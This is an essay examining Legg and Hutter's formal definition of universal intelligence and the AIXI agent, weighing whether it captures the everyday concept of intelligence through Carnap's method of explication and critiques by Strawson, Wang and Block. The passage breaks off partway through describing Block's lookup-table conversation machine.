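# Does a Mathematical Definition of Superintelligence Capture Intelligence?

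## The formal definition of intelligence and the ideal agent that maximises it

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how intelligent an agent is, whether a person, an animal or a machine. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The measure gives each agent a single number, which is the sum of the rewards the agent can expect to earn in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more than complex ones.

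AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest possible score, though no computer can run it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Legg and Hutter, who are both now at Google DeepMind, still treats AIXI as the theoretical limit of superintelligence. The report uses the score informally, as the scale along which machines might move beyond the human level.

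Legg and Hutter wanted a new measure of intelligence because the existing ones work poorly for anything but people. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. A relative score would mean little for a machine, which might outperform its rivals by orders of magnitude and whose rivals change every year. Any computer can now easily perform the feats of memory and arithmetic that once seemed to be signs of intelligence. The same questions also can't be used to test a fly, a dog and a chess program. Legg and Hutter therefore looked for an absolute scale that doesn't depend on particular senses, goals or hardware.

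### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter began by collecting more than 70 definitions of intelligence, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Their 2007 paper compares ten from psychologists. Alfred Binet, who built the first modern intelligence test, stressed good judgement and adapting to circumstances. David Wechsler, whose tests are still widely used, wrote of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment, and Robert Sternberg of skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life. Legg and Hutter argue that all ten describe an individual who faces something outside itself and succeeds or fails there at some goal. The stress on learning also implies that the individual does not fully know its surroundings in advance. They condense these ideas into one sentence, in which intelligence is a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals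 in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter deliberately left memory, reasoning, planning and language out of their definition. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities. An agent without them would still rank low because it would fail in many environments, and an agent that succeeded by some means no human possesses would rank high.

Expressing the sentence mathematically requires an agent, an environment and a goal. All three come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent, written $\pi$, is a rule that maps every history of actions, observations and rewards to a next action, or to a probability for each possible action. The environment, written $\mu$, is a similar rule that gives the probability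 of every possible next observation and reward. The framework places no limits on how the agent works inside, so $\pi$ could describe a program or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game. In each round somebody tosses two fifty-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, for a reward of 1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so no strategy does better than always guessing "one". If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%, so an agent that keeps count will switch to guessing "two".

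Reward represents the agent's goal. One could explain a task in words to a person, but not to a dog or most machines, so Legg and Hutter, like animal trainers, reward the behaviour they want. In a narrow sense, every agent then has the same fixed aim, to collect reward. In a broader sense, the aim varies with the environment, because one environment rewards winning at chess and another rewards solving a puzzle. Specifying a new environment is therefore enough to set an agent a new task.

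"Collect reward" is still ambiguous about time. Take an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and a second one that explores for eighty rounds at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second 36. The second draws level at round 640 and leads from then on. Researchers usually settle such comparisons by discounting, that is, by multiplying each reward by a factor that shrinks with every step into the future. With a factor of 0.95 per step, an agent plans about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for every such horizon some task needs a longer one, and that a free parameter would give them a whole range of definitions when they wanted one. Their solution is to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then simply the expected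 sum of all its rewards:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Some environments give most of their reward early and others give it late, so the preference between earlier and later reward is now part of each environment.

Legg and Hutter interpret the "wide range of environments" as every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the largest class they consider workable. The class of all probability distributions would be broader, but many of those have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in them, and most contain hardly any structure for an agent to learn. Computable environments can still involve chance, because the definition requires only that their probabilities be computable. No program will print a typical infinite sequence of coin tosses, but a very short one can calculate that heads has a probability of one half.

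Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight in a finite sum. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. A person who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58 next. Under this weighting, an agent that favours simple hypotheses will receive more reward on average.

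Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, gives "simple" an exact meaning. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed reference machine, in effect a chosen programming language. The choice of machine can alter the ranking of agents. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a long string of random digits almost always has high complexity because no short program prints it. To apply $K$ to environments, one numbers all the computable ones and takes the complexity of an environment's number. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), explains why the size of the number would not measure complexity. The number $2^{1000}$ is enormous but easy to describe, and it contains less information than a far smaller number made of 100 random binary digits.

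Complexity here concerns the description of an environment and has no fixed relation to how difficult the environment is. For example, an intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but as easy as an environment can be.

Each environment receives the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so that every additional bit of description halves the weight. The halving corresponds to a lottery: it is the chance that a run of fair coin tosses, written down as ones and zeros, happens to spell out that environment's shortest program. The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum over the set $E$ of all the environments admitted:

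$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Every part of the informal sentence has a counterpart in the formula. The value $V$ represents the ability to achieve goals, and the sum over $E$ represents the wide range of environments. The weight encodes Occam's razor.

To see how the weights work, suppose that only three environments exist, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A generalist does very well in the simplest, moderately well in the next and badly in the most complex. A specialist has mastered the most complex environment but does poorly in the other two.

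| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Adds to score | Specialist's value | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.2 | 0.0250 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.2 | 0.0063 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.0010 |
| **Total** | | | **0.128** | | **0.032** |

The generalist scores about four times as much. The specialist's perfect result in the 10-bit environment adds less than 0.001 to its total, and perfect results in 128 different 10-bit environments would equal one perfect result in the 3-bit environment. Unlike this toy example, the real sum has infinitely many terms, and nobody can calculate its weights exactly because no general procedure exists for computing $K$.

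### Solomonoff induction and the universal prior

The weights come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The theory starts from Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs in response to evidence. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

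Legg gives the example of a coin that has either two heads, two tails or one of each, with each possibility starting at a probability of one third. Four tosses all come up heads, which rules out the two-tailed coin. A fair coin would produce four heads only one time in sixteen, so the two-headed coin now has a probability of 16/17 and the fair coin 1/17. Averaging the predictions of the two remaining hypotheses, weighted by these probabilities, gives a 33/34 chance of heads on the fifth toss.

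Bayesian prediction requires a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. Statisticians have long argued about where priors should come from, since the choice can decide the result when data are scarce or models are complicated. Solomonoff proposed using the same hypotheses and priors for every problem. His set includes all computable hypotheses, and those with shorter programs get higher prior probability. No hypothesis starts at zero, which follows the Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts, and simpler hypotheses start with higher probability, as Occam's razor requires. This weighting is called the universal prior, and Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction that starts from it.

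The prior is commonly defined in two ways. The first is the probability that the reference machine's output begins with a given string when the machine runs random bits as its program. The second is an average of all the computable hypotheses with weights $2^{-K}$. For predicting sequences, the two versions agree up to a constant factor, and researchers still commonly use them interchangeably, as in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026).

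In 1978 Solomonoff proved a bound on this method's total prediction error. When a computable distribution $\mu$ generates a binary sequence, the error at each step is the expected squared difference between the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the next digit and the true probability. Over the whole infinite sequence, these errors add up to at most $\frac{\ln 2}{2}K(\mu)$, or roughly 0.35 for each bit of complexity. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total is at most about 35. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. The proof relies on the mixture including the true hypothesis from the start with a weight of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which limits how much worse the mixture's predictions can be than those of the true hypothesis. Legg remarks that one might consider the problem of induction solved if the method were computable.

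### AIXI

Solomonoff induction predicts events without influencing them, as an astronomer predicts the movements of planets. A chess player must also choose moves, which change what happens next. Hutter added a way to choose actions by combining Solomonoff induction with decision theory.

An agent that knows exactly which environment it is in can choose an action by searching through every possible future. For each available action, it lists the environment's possible responses and their probabilities, then the actions it could take after each response, and so on to the end. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose well later. Such an agent is optimal, but only because it has been told which environment it is in. Hutter defined an agent called AIXI by replacing the known environment with the universal mixture of all computable environments,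 which the agent revises as it gains experience.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent in one line. For an agent that will live for $m$ steps, the action at step $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

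The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length and $U$ is the reference machine that runs it. The last sum runs over the programs that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly this series of observations and rewards, and short programs contribute most. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. To the left of the brackets, sums that average over what the environment might do alternate with maxima that pick the agent's best action.

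AIXI needs no separate rule for learning, because any program whose output conflicts with what the agent has observed drops out of the sum. It also needs no curiosity bonus to make it explore. Genewein and colleagues explain that an action that usefully reduces uncertainty leads to higher expected reward later, so the action already scores higher in the agent's calculation. Once the agent is sure enough of its surroundings, it stops exploring.

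An agent's intelligence score $\Upsilon$ equals its expected reward in the universal mixture, which is what AIXI maximises. So no agent can score higher than AIXI on the same reference machine, provided that AIXI's finite lifetime or discounting is replaced by the rule that total reward never exceeds 1. Legg calls AIXI's score an upper bound on the intelligence of all future machines, however powerful their hardware and algorithms.

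The bound holds by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived their score from an ordering of agents in Hutter's original theory that already put AIXI first. Legg describes this as taking a theory built to define powerful agents and turning it around to define intelligence. Support for the definition would therefore have to come from what AIXI can do, not from its place at the top.

AIXI has the highest weighted average performance across environments, but it is not the best agent in every one. Legg repeats Hutter's example of an agent facing two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful reward forever and the other to none, and the agent cannot go back. An agent designed for that environment opens the right door, while AIXI, like any agent that doesn't start with the answer, has to guess. Hutter did prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well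 in every environment and strictly better in at least one. But many agents can be Pareto optimal, and the proof does not rule out that all of them do badly.

A stronger theorem concerns variants of AIXI whose mixture covers only a chosen class of environments. If any single agent can learn to approach optimal performance throughout the class, the variant can too. The theorem does not bound how long this learning takes. Legg imagines a row of buttons, only one of which gives a reward. With 1,000 buttons, about 10 bits specify the right one, but an agent that doesn't know which it is and presses them in turn will need about 500 attempts on average. No guarantee as strong as Solomonoff's can hold in general when actions matter, and Legg calls the shortage of results on speed a significant weakness of the theory.

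### How simple agents rank

Nobody can compute a real agent's score, but we can still argue about which of two agents would score higher. Legg and Hutter do this for a few simple agents.

An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. It gets some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it misses even the most obvious regularities. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but that environment has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other environment.

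Both rank below an agent with no special skill. This agent keeps a table of its observations, the actions it took and the rewards that followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Many environments, both simple and complex, have some structure that such a table can exploit.

The table learner still misses easy patterns. In one environment the agent earns a reward each time its action differs from its previous one, so it only needs to alternate between "up" and "down". It can learn this if its table covers the last two steps, but not if the table ignores the previous action. In another environment the agent earns a small reward for resting at the foot of a playground slide. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next step earns a larger reward. Rewards shrink over time to keep the total bounded,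 but climbing and then sliding still earns more than five times as much as resting for two steps. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays on the ground, apart from occasional random moves, while one that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards climbs. Legg and Hutter conclude that each extension of the table learner has a higher universal intelligence than the one before.

Legg and Hutter's ordering matches most people's intuitions, though it rests on informal argument. For instance, a larger table takes longer to fill, so the extended learner may lose reward early on in environments where the smaller table was enough. They do not calculate the size of this loss. They also acknowledge that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more sophisticated agents would score higher.

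A year later Legg pointed out that an agent that can only learn to predict endless zeros or endless ones scores higher on universal intelligence than Deep Blue, though hardly anyone would call it cleverer. Environments of this kind have very short programs, so they carry far more weight than chess. Legg accepts the result and explains it by the measure's strong emphasis on simple problems. He argues that such cases arise only with artificial constructions, since any human who can play chess can also learn to predict a row of zeros. He also concludes that, judged by universal intelligence, AI research had gone backwards as it built increasingly specialised systems.

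Legg and Hutter leave open how high humans would score on their measure, even though everybody takes human intelligence for granted. In simple environments, a person should spot the pattern and exploit it. They are unsure about complex environments, because much of the human brain is set up to process signals from the human senses, and the formula gives such signals no special status. They raise the possibility that the human score is not "that high compared to some machine learning algorithms", but say that this is hard to know without experiments.

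### The claims made for the definition

Legg and Hutter judge their definition by the properties they would want in a good test of intelligence. They concede that it is not a test, since nobody can compute it, but they rate it highly as a definition. It puts all agents on one absolute scale, from random behaviour to AIXI, and because it is an equation, it leaves little room for ambiguity. Hutter later described it as "formal, objective and non-anthropocentric".

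Legg and Hutter call the measure objective, meaning that no human judgement enters the score. They contrast it with the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a person in typed conversation, so the result depends on who the judges are. In at least one such contest, a human failed because a judge thought nobody could know so much about Shakespeare. They also claim that the measure is not centred on humans, because the formula takes both its environments and their weights from universal computation, whereas a conventional intelligence test reflects its designers' views about which abilities matter and how much. They regard universal computation as a fundamental notion that belongs to no culture or species, since every proposed model of computation has turned out to be equivalent in power. They admit that some bias remains, because somebody has to choose the reference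 machine.

The claim Legg and Hutter consider most important is that their formula is valid, meaning that it describes something one can reasonably call intelligence. They base this claim on the derivation. If the informal sentence is acceptable and each formal step preserves its meaning, then the formula is acceptable too. A critic can therefore attack either the sentence or any of the steps. Hutter adds that familiar marks of intelligence such as reasoning, creativity and problem solving should emerge in AIXI without anyone building them in, because they help an agent collect reward. He acknowledges that most of these claims have not yet been proved.

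The last claim does not depend on validity. An agent with a high score must perform well in most simple environments and in many moderately complex ones, so it would be powerful and useful. Legg and Hutter therefore call the measure meaningful whether or not one considers it a measure of intelligence. This claim is much easier to defend than validity, and it would still hold if the sentence or one of the steps failed. It also establishes less, because a quantity can be worth measuring without being intelligence.

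## When a formal definition captures an everyday concept

Testing Legg and Hutter's claim of validity means comparing their equation with the word "intelligence", which has no agreed meaning. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty with "probability", which had rival definitions. In a 1950 book, he described a method for such cases that he called explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that serves the same purposes.

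### Carnap's tests and Strawson's objection

Carnap judged a replacement by four properties. It should be similar enough to the old concept that people can use it in most cases where they used the old one. It should be exact, with explicit rules that connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, meaning that it helps scientists state many general laws. It should also be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

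In *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, Pinder (2018) explains the tests with one of Carnap's examples, replacing "warmer" with "temperature". When one object feels warmer than another, its temperature is usually higher. Thermometers give the new term exact rules of use. Temperature also appears in general laws, such as the one relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Both the rules and the laws are simple.

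A replacement can pass each test to a greater or lesser degree, and the tests can conflict. Biologists gave up some similarity when they stopped counting whales as fish, but gained a more useful category. Carnap therefore thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, adds that several replacements for one concept can coexist and serve different purposes.

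Before we replace a word with a formal definition, we have to specify which use of the word we mean. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, defined "true" as it applies to sentences, not as it is used in "a true friend". Carnap concluded that people had been using "probability" for two concepts, how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and how often an event happens in the long run. He found no broader concept covering both. Definitions of probability that seemed to compete could therefore each be satisfactory for a different concept.

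The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one can change the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder reconstructs the objection using the example of a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems mistaken, but a plate can't be both warm and cold, so it seems to follow that it is neither. The puzzle disappears if they discuss temperature instead, because a thermometer can show that one of them is wrong. But measuring the temperature doesn't explain why the argument about warmth seemed convincing, so anyone who wanted to understand warmth still doesn't understand it.

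Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs. Nobody, he argued, criticises a bacteriologist for using a microtome, a tool for cutting very thin slices, instead of learning to use the knife properly. Pinder agrees with another philosopher, Patrick Maher, that this analogy misses the point, because the bacteriologist wasn't trying to solve a problem about the knife. Replacing a concept is harmless when one isn't trying to understand the old one. For example, the astronomers who redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto wanted a principled way to classify objects, and it didn't matter to them why the everyday notion was confusing.

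A researcher who wants a target can adopt universal intelligence in the same way. But someone who asks whether a machine is really intelligent is asking about the everyday concept, and needs evidence that the score tracks it. Maher describes one possible kind of evidence, agreement between the exact concept and the everyday one in the cases we can check. Such agreement gives us some reason to trust the exact concept in a case we can't check.

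### Two successful definitions

Computability is probably the best example of an exact definition that captured an informal idea. In the 1930s mathematicians wanted to know what a person could calculate by following fixed rules, given unlimited time and paper. Alonzo Church answered with a system for rewriting formulas, Kurt Gödel with equations that define functions, and Alan Turing with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The three definitions look very different, but Church, Turing and Stephen Kleene proved that they describe the same functions.

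No theorem can prove that Turing's machine matches the informal idea of computation, because the informal idea is not mathematical. But the agreement between such different approaches is strong evidence that it does, since they would be unlikely to pick out the same functions by coincidence.

Legg and Hutter offer randomness as a parallel to their definition. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence of digits as random if it passes every statistical test of a broad, computable kind. Under an equivalent definition, based on Kolmogorov complexity, a sequence is random if no program can compress any of its opening stretches by more than some fixed number of bits. Under a third equivalent definition, a sequence is random if no betting strategy of a suitable computable kind can win unlimited money on it. Definitions of randomness agree less completely than definitions of computability,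 because somewhat narrower classes of tests or bets give definitions that accept more sequences as random.

Legg and Hutter use the parallel with randomness to defend their uncomputable definition. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but if mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define the ideal and accept that tests can only approximate it. This is a good answer to the complaint that an uncomputable definition is impractical, but it doesn't show that they have chosen the right ideal. Martin-Löf's definition gained acceptance partly because other approaches to defining randomness turned out to be equivalent to it.

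There is no comparable agreement on what intelligence is. *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence* (2025) compares five well-known accounts, by Plato, Kant, Wechsler, Turing and the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, and finds that they only partly correspond. *On the universal definition of intelligence* cites a survey of experts in which only 56% agreed with the most popular of nine definitions.

There are few formal definitions of intelligence, and most draw on the same earlier work. In the C-Test, designed by José Hernández-Orallo, the subject completes sequences of letters whose difficulty depends on their complexity. The test resembles universal intelligence partly because both grew out of the work of Solomonoff and Kolmogorov. But the C-Test only measures the ability to find patterns, while universal intelligence also measures an agent's ability to influence its surroundings.

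The nearest thing to an independent discovery of universal intelligence is an unpublished report by W. D. Smith, who described it as largely a "rediscovery of recent work by Marcus Hutter". Legg and Hutter think this exaggerates the similarity. Smith's agents are also scored on a series of problems, but he allows only problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly, and he leaves researchers to invent them. Nobody has proved that his scores and universal intelligence would rank agents in the same order.

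The definitions even conflict on whether AIXI is intelligent. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defends his definition, which came first in the survey. It requires an intelligent system to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, has unlimited computing power, so it does not meet Wang's definition.

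According to Legg and Hutter, standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing when used properly, and their results are stable and predict academic success. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a general factor called *g*.

But this agreement concerns differences between people. A computer could combine separate programs for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, earn a respectable IQ score and be useless at everything else. Wang explains that people start with similar innate abilities, so someone who solves more problems has probably learned better. A machine's score doesn't support this inference, because an engineer may have built the machine for the test.

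### The argument for the formula

Without independent agreement, Legg and Hutter's case depends on how they derived the formula and how it behaves. Their argument has three premises:

1. Their sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments distils what experts mean by intelligence.
2. Each step from the sentence to the formula preserves its meaning.
3. The formula ranks simple agents sensibly.

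In "Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence", Legg and Hutter conclude that their formula defines intelligence, though they put this more cautiously in some places than in others. In their discussion of validity, they write that the result "can reasonably be described as a formal definition of intelligence", which leaves room for other definitions. In the abstract, they write that the equation captures the concept of machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense".

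#### Does the sentence distil expert opinion?

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, list some 70 definitions from organisations, psychologists and AI researchers, the largest collection they knew of. They derive their own one-sentence definition from ten that, in their view, take a similar perspective. The ten agree partly because Legg and Hutter chose them that way, so their agreement can't show that experts agree in general.

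Legg and Hutter also discuss definitions outside the ten, and argue that most are compatible with theirs. Their argument is sometimes convincing, as with one psychologist's 1921 definition of intelligence as the capacity for knowledge and the possession of it. They ask whether this would make a library intelligent, and answer that knowledge counts only if one can use it.

Other definitions are harder to capture formally. Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", which raises the question of whether a young child, who may learn faster than an adult but can do less, is as intelligent. Legg and Hutter call this a fundamental point of divergence and decide in favour of learning as quickly as the problem allows.

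The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, a general ability to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. Legg and Hutter accept that these are two distinct meanings of the word. Carnap's treatment of probability suggests giving each its own definition. But universal intelligence mixes them, because an agent can earn reward either by learning quickly or by starting with the right knowledge.

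The sentence also leaves out the thinking behind success, which several of the ten definitions include. Wechsler mentioned thinking rationally as well as acting effectively. The American Psychological Association wrote of overcoming obstacles "by taking thought", and Dean Simonton of cognitive capacities that enable a person to thrive. These definitions treat success as a sign of intelligence, while Legg and Hutter's sentence treats success itself as the measure. They chose this deliberately, but it goes further than summarising what the experts said.

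A more radical objection is that intelligence is a family of abilities with no common essence. Louis Thurstone identified seven primary mental abilities, including word fluency and spatial visualisation. Howard Gardner argued that musical, bodily and interpersonal abilities, among others, are separate intelligences. J. P. Guilford divided the intellect into 120 categories, and later 150. If they are right, no definition can capture what Legg and Hutter call "the essence of intelligence in its most general form".

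Legg and Hutter describe a popular compromise, with *g* at the top of a hierarchy and more specialised abilities below it. This works fairly well for people, but *g* is a statistical pattern in human test scores, and nobody has shown that it extends to every possible agent. A single score is still possible without *g*, just as a school can average a pupil's marks in music and physics. But the ranking then depends partly on the weights, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that choosing them is a fundamental problem. The family view therefore counts against the claim to have found an essence, but it doesn't rule out the formula as an explication, since Carnap never required a concept to have an essence.

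#### Do the steps preserve the meaning?

The second premise is weaker than it looks because some of the steps add new content, most clearly the one that introduces Occam's razor. The sentence contains nothing about simplicity, and Legg and Hutter concede that people don't usually mention Occam's razor when they define intelligence.

They defend the addition partly with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Players who say yes get the note, and players who say no lose it. Any intelligent player will soon say yes every time. But the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round, which the players don't know. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive.

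Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the actions one should expect to succeed, given what one knows, rather than simply succeeding. An agent's experience is usually consistent with many explanations, so the agent also needs some prior preference among them, and Occam's razor provides one. They therefore weight the environments so that agents that use the razor correctly receive more reward on average.

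This is a reasonable argument, but it adds a theory of good reasoning to the original sentence. Someone could accept the sentence but reject the theory, or accept both but prefer a different measure of simplicity. Legg and Hutter also turn goals into a reward signal and a "wide range" of environments into every computable environment. Each change may seem small, but together they can take the definition far from the original sentence.

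They acknowledge that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they exclude this case because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. That is sensible for engineers, though it narrows the concept of intelligence.

#### Does the ranking support the formula?

The ranking of simple agents is only weak evidence that the formal definition resembles the everyday concept, because almost any measure that averages performance over many small tasks would put a table learner above an agent that acts at random. Legg and Hutter report that the ordering of their simple agents is not particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine. This is reassuring, but it also means that we can't use the ordering to check whether they chose the right weights.

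Carnap could compare temperature with countless cases in which one thing felt warmer than another. Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence of a person, a crow or a modern AI system, so the score can't be checked against everyday judgments in the same way. In one of the few comparisons available, the score conflicts with those judgments by ranking an agent that can only predict endless zeros or endless ones above Deep Blue. One mismatch doesn't rule out a definition. Biologists accepted a bigger one when they stopped classifying whales as fish, and they got a better science of animals in return. Legg and Hutter would need to show that their formula is fruitful enough to make up for its odd results.

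### What a working definition must do

Wang applies Carnap's tests to intelligence. He distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets a goal for research. A working definition of intelligence must apply to an ordinary human, but must not depend so closely on human traits that it rules out other kinds of intelligence. It should avoid terms as vague as the one it defines, such as "mind" or "thinking". It should also guide the design of a system and show which features of human intelligence an engineer can ignore. When these requirements conflict, researchers must decide how much each one matters, which Wang considers a subjective decision.

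By these standards, Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition but sees problems with its similarity and fruitfulness, though he doesn't call it wrong. He argues that a theory of AI makes claims about the world, so one can't evaluate it as pure mathematics. Even exact mathematics leaves room for dispute when people apply it. The axioms of probability are precise, for example, but philosophers still argue about what a probability is.

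One of Wang's requirements, that a definition must not count conventional computers as intelligent even to a low degree, seems too strict. Universal intelligence gives a positive score to almost anything, including an agent that acts at random, but a scale can be useful without marking the point at which the everyday word begins to apply. A thermometer gives a reading for ice, for example, but that doesn't mean ice is warm.

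*On the universal definition of intelligence* also uses Carnap's tests, and criticises the approach as too broad. It groups Legg and Hutter's definition with others that emphasise adaptation to an environment, and objects that tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing and extreme pressure, would then count as highly intelligent. The objection works if adaptation means survival, but not against Legg and Hutter's formula, because surviving a freeze wouldn't help a tardigrade find rewarding actions in thousands of unfamiliar environments.

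The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published several commentaries on Wang's article. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, because people judge animals and human experts partly by what they achieve. This would bring Wang's view a little closer to Legg and Hutter's. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang offers only a theory of what intelligence is. The same could be said of universal intelligence, and a theory, unlike a stipulated meaning, needs evidence. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, says Wang's article argues for both a definition and an associated research project. Legg and Hutter's definition is similarly linked to Hutter's work on AIXI. Such links are natural, since a working definition is supposed to guide research, but they make agreement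 from outside the project more valuable.

### Three claims behind the word "meaningful"

Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence "inherently meaningful". The word could cover three different claims.

The first is that the quantity is well defined, which is true once the reference machine is fixed. No agent's value in any environment exceeds 1, and the weights have a finite total, so every agent has a definite score even though nobody can calculate it. But a quantity can be well defined and have nothing to do with intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which is exact, simple and easy to measure.

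The three premises are meant to support the second claim, that the quantity matches the ordinary or psychological concept of intelligence. They make the formula a serious candidate, but they are much weaker than the evidence for Turing's definition of computability.

The third claim is that the quantity is what matters in debates about powerful AI. Those debates mostly use other standards, even when Legg takes part. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, quotes Legg's explanation of artificial general intelligence as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. This standard compares machines with people, a comparison that universal intelligence was designed to avoid. Marcus complains that it also differs from the one he and Legg had discussed publicly a year earlier. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*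 reports on a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that some of today's AI systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". People on both sides are arguing about which human abilities machines have, and they can do that without the formula.

Legg and Hutter's fallback is that a high-scoring agent would be powerful whether or not one calls it intelligent. This defends their definition as useful but gives up the claim that it captures the everyday concept of intelligence. In Carnap's terms, they would be offering a specialized tool (the microtome) without claiming that it explains the everyday one (the pocketknife). They could then no longer draw conclusions about intelligence from the formula alone. AIXI would still have the highest possible score, but calling it the limit of superintelligence would require a separate argument.

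The fallback supports only part of the third claim. If a very high score guarantees broad competence, people have a reason to pay attention to any agent with such a score. But a low score doesn't show that an agent is safe to ignore. A program that could only break into computer networks would score very low, as Deep Blue does, but could still do enormous damage.

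## Good performance without understanding or efficiency

An agent might also score very highly without being intelligent in the everyday sense. Universal intelligence depends only on the actions an agent takes in response to its observations and rewards. Two agents that always act alike have the same score, even if one reasons its way to each action and the other looks it up in a list. Legg and Hutter intended this. In response to R. R. Gudwin, who judged intelligent systems partly by their architecture and algorithms, they say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside.

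Philosophers had objected to purely behavioural accounts of intelligence decades earlier. The two best-known objections, by Ned Block and John Searle, concern machines that can hold a conversation, but both also apply to a score based on reward.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test without thinking. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Block supposes that a huge team of programmers lists every one in which one party's remarks are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three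 sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

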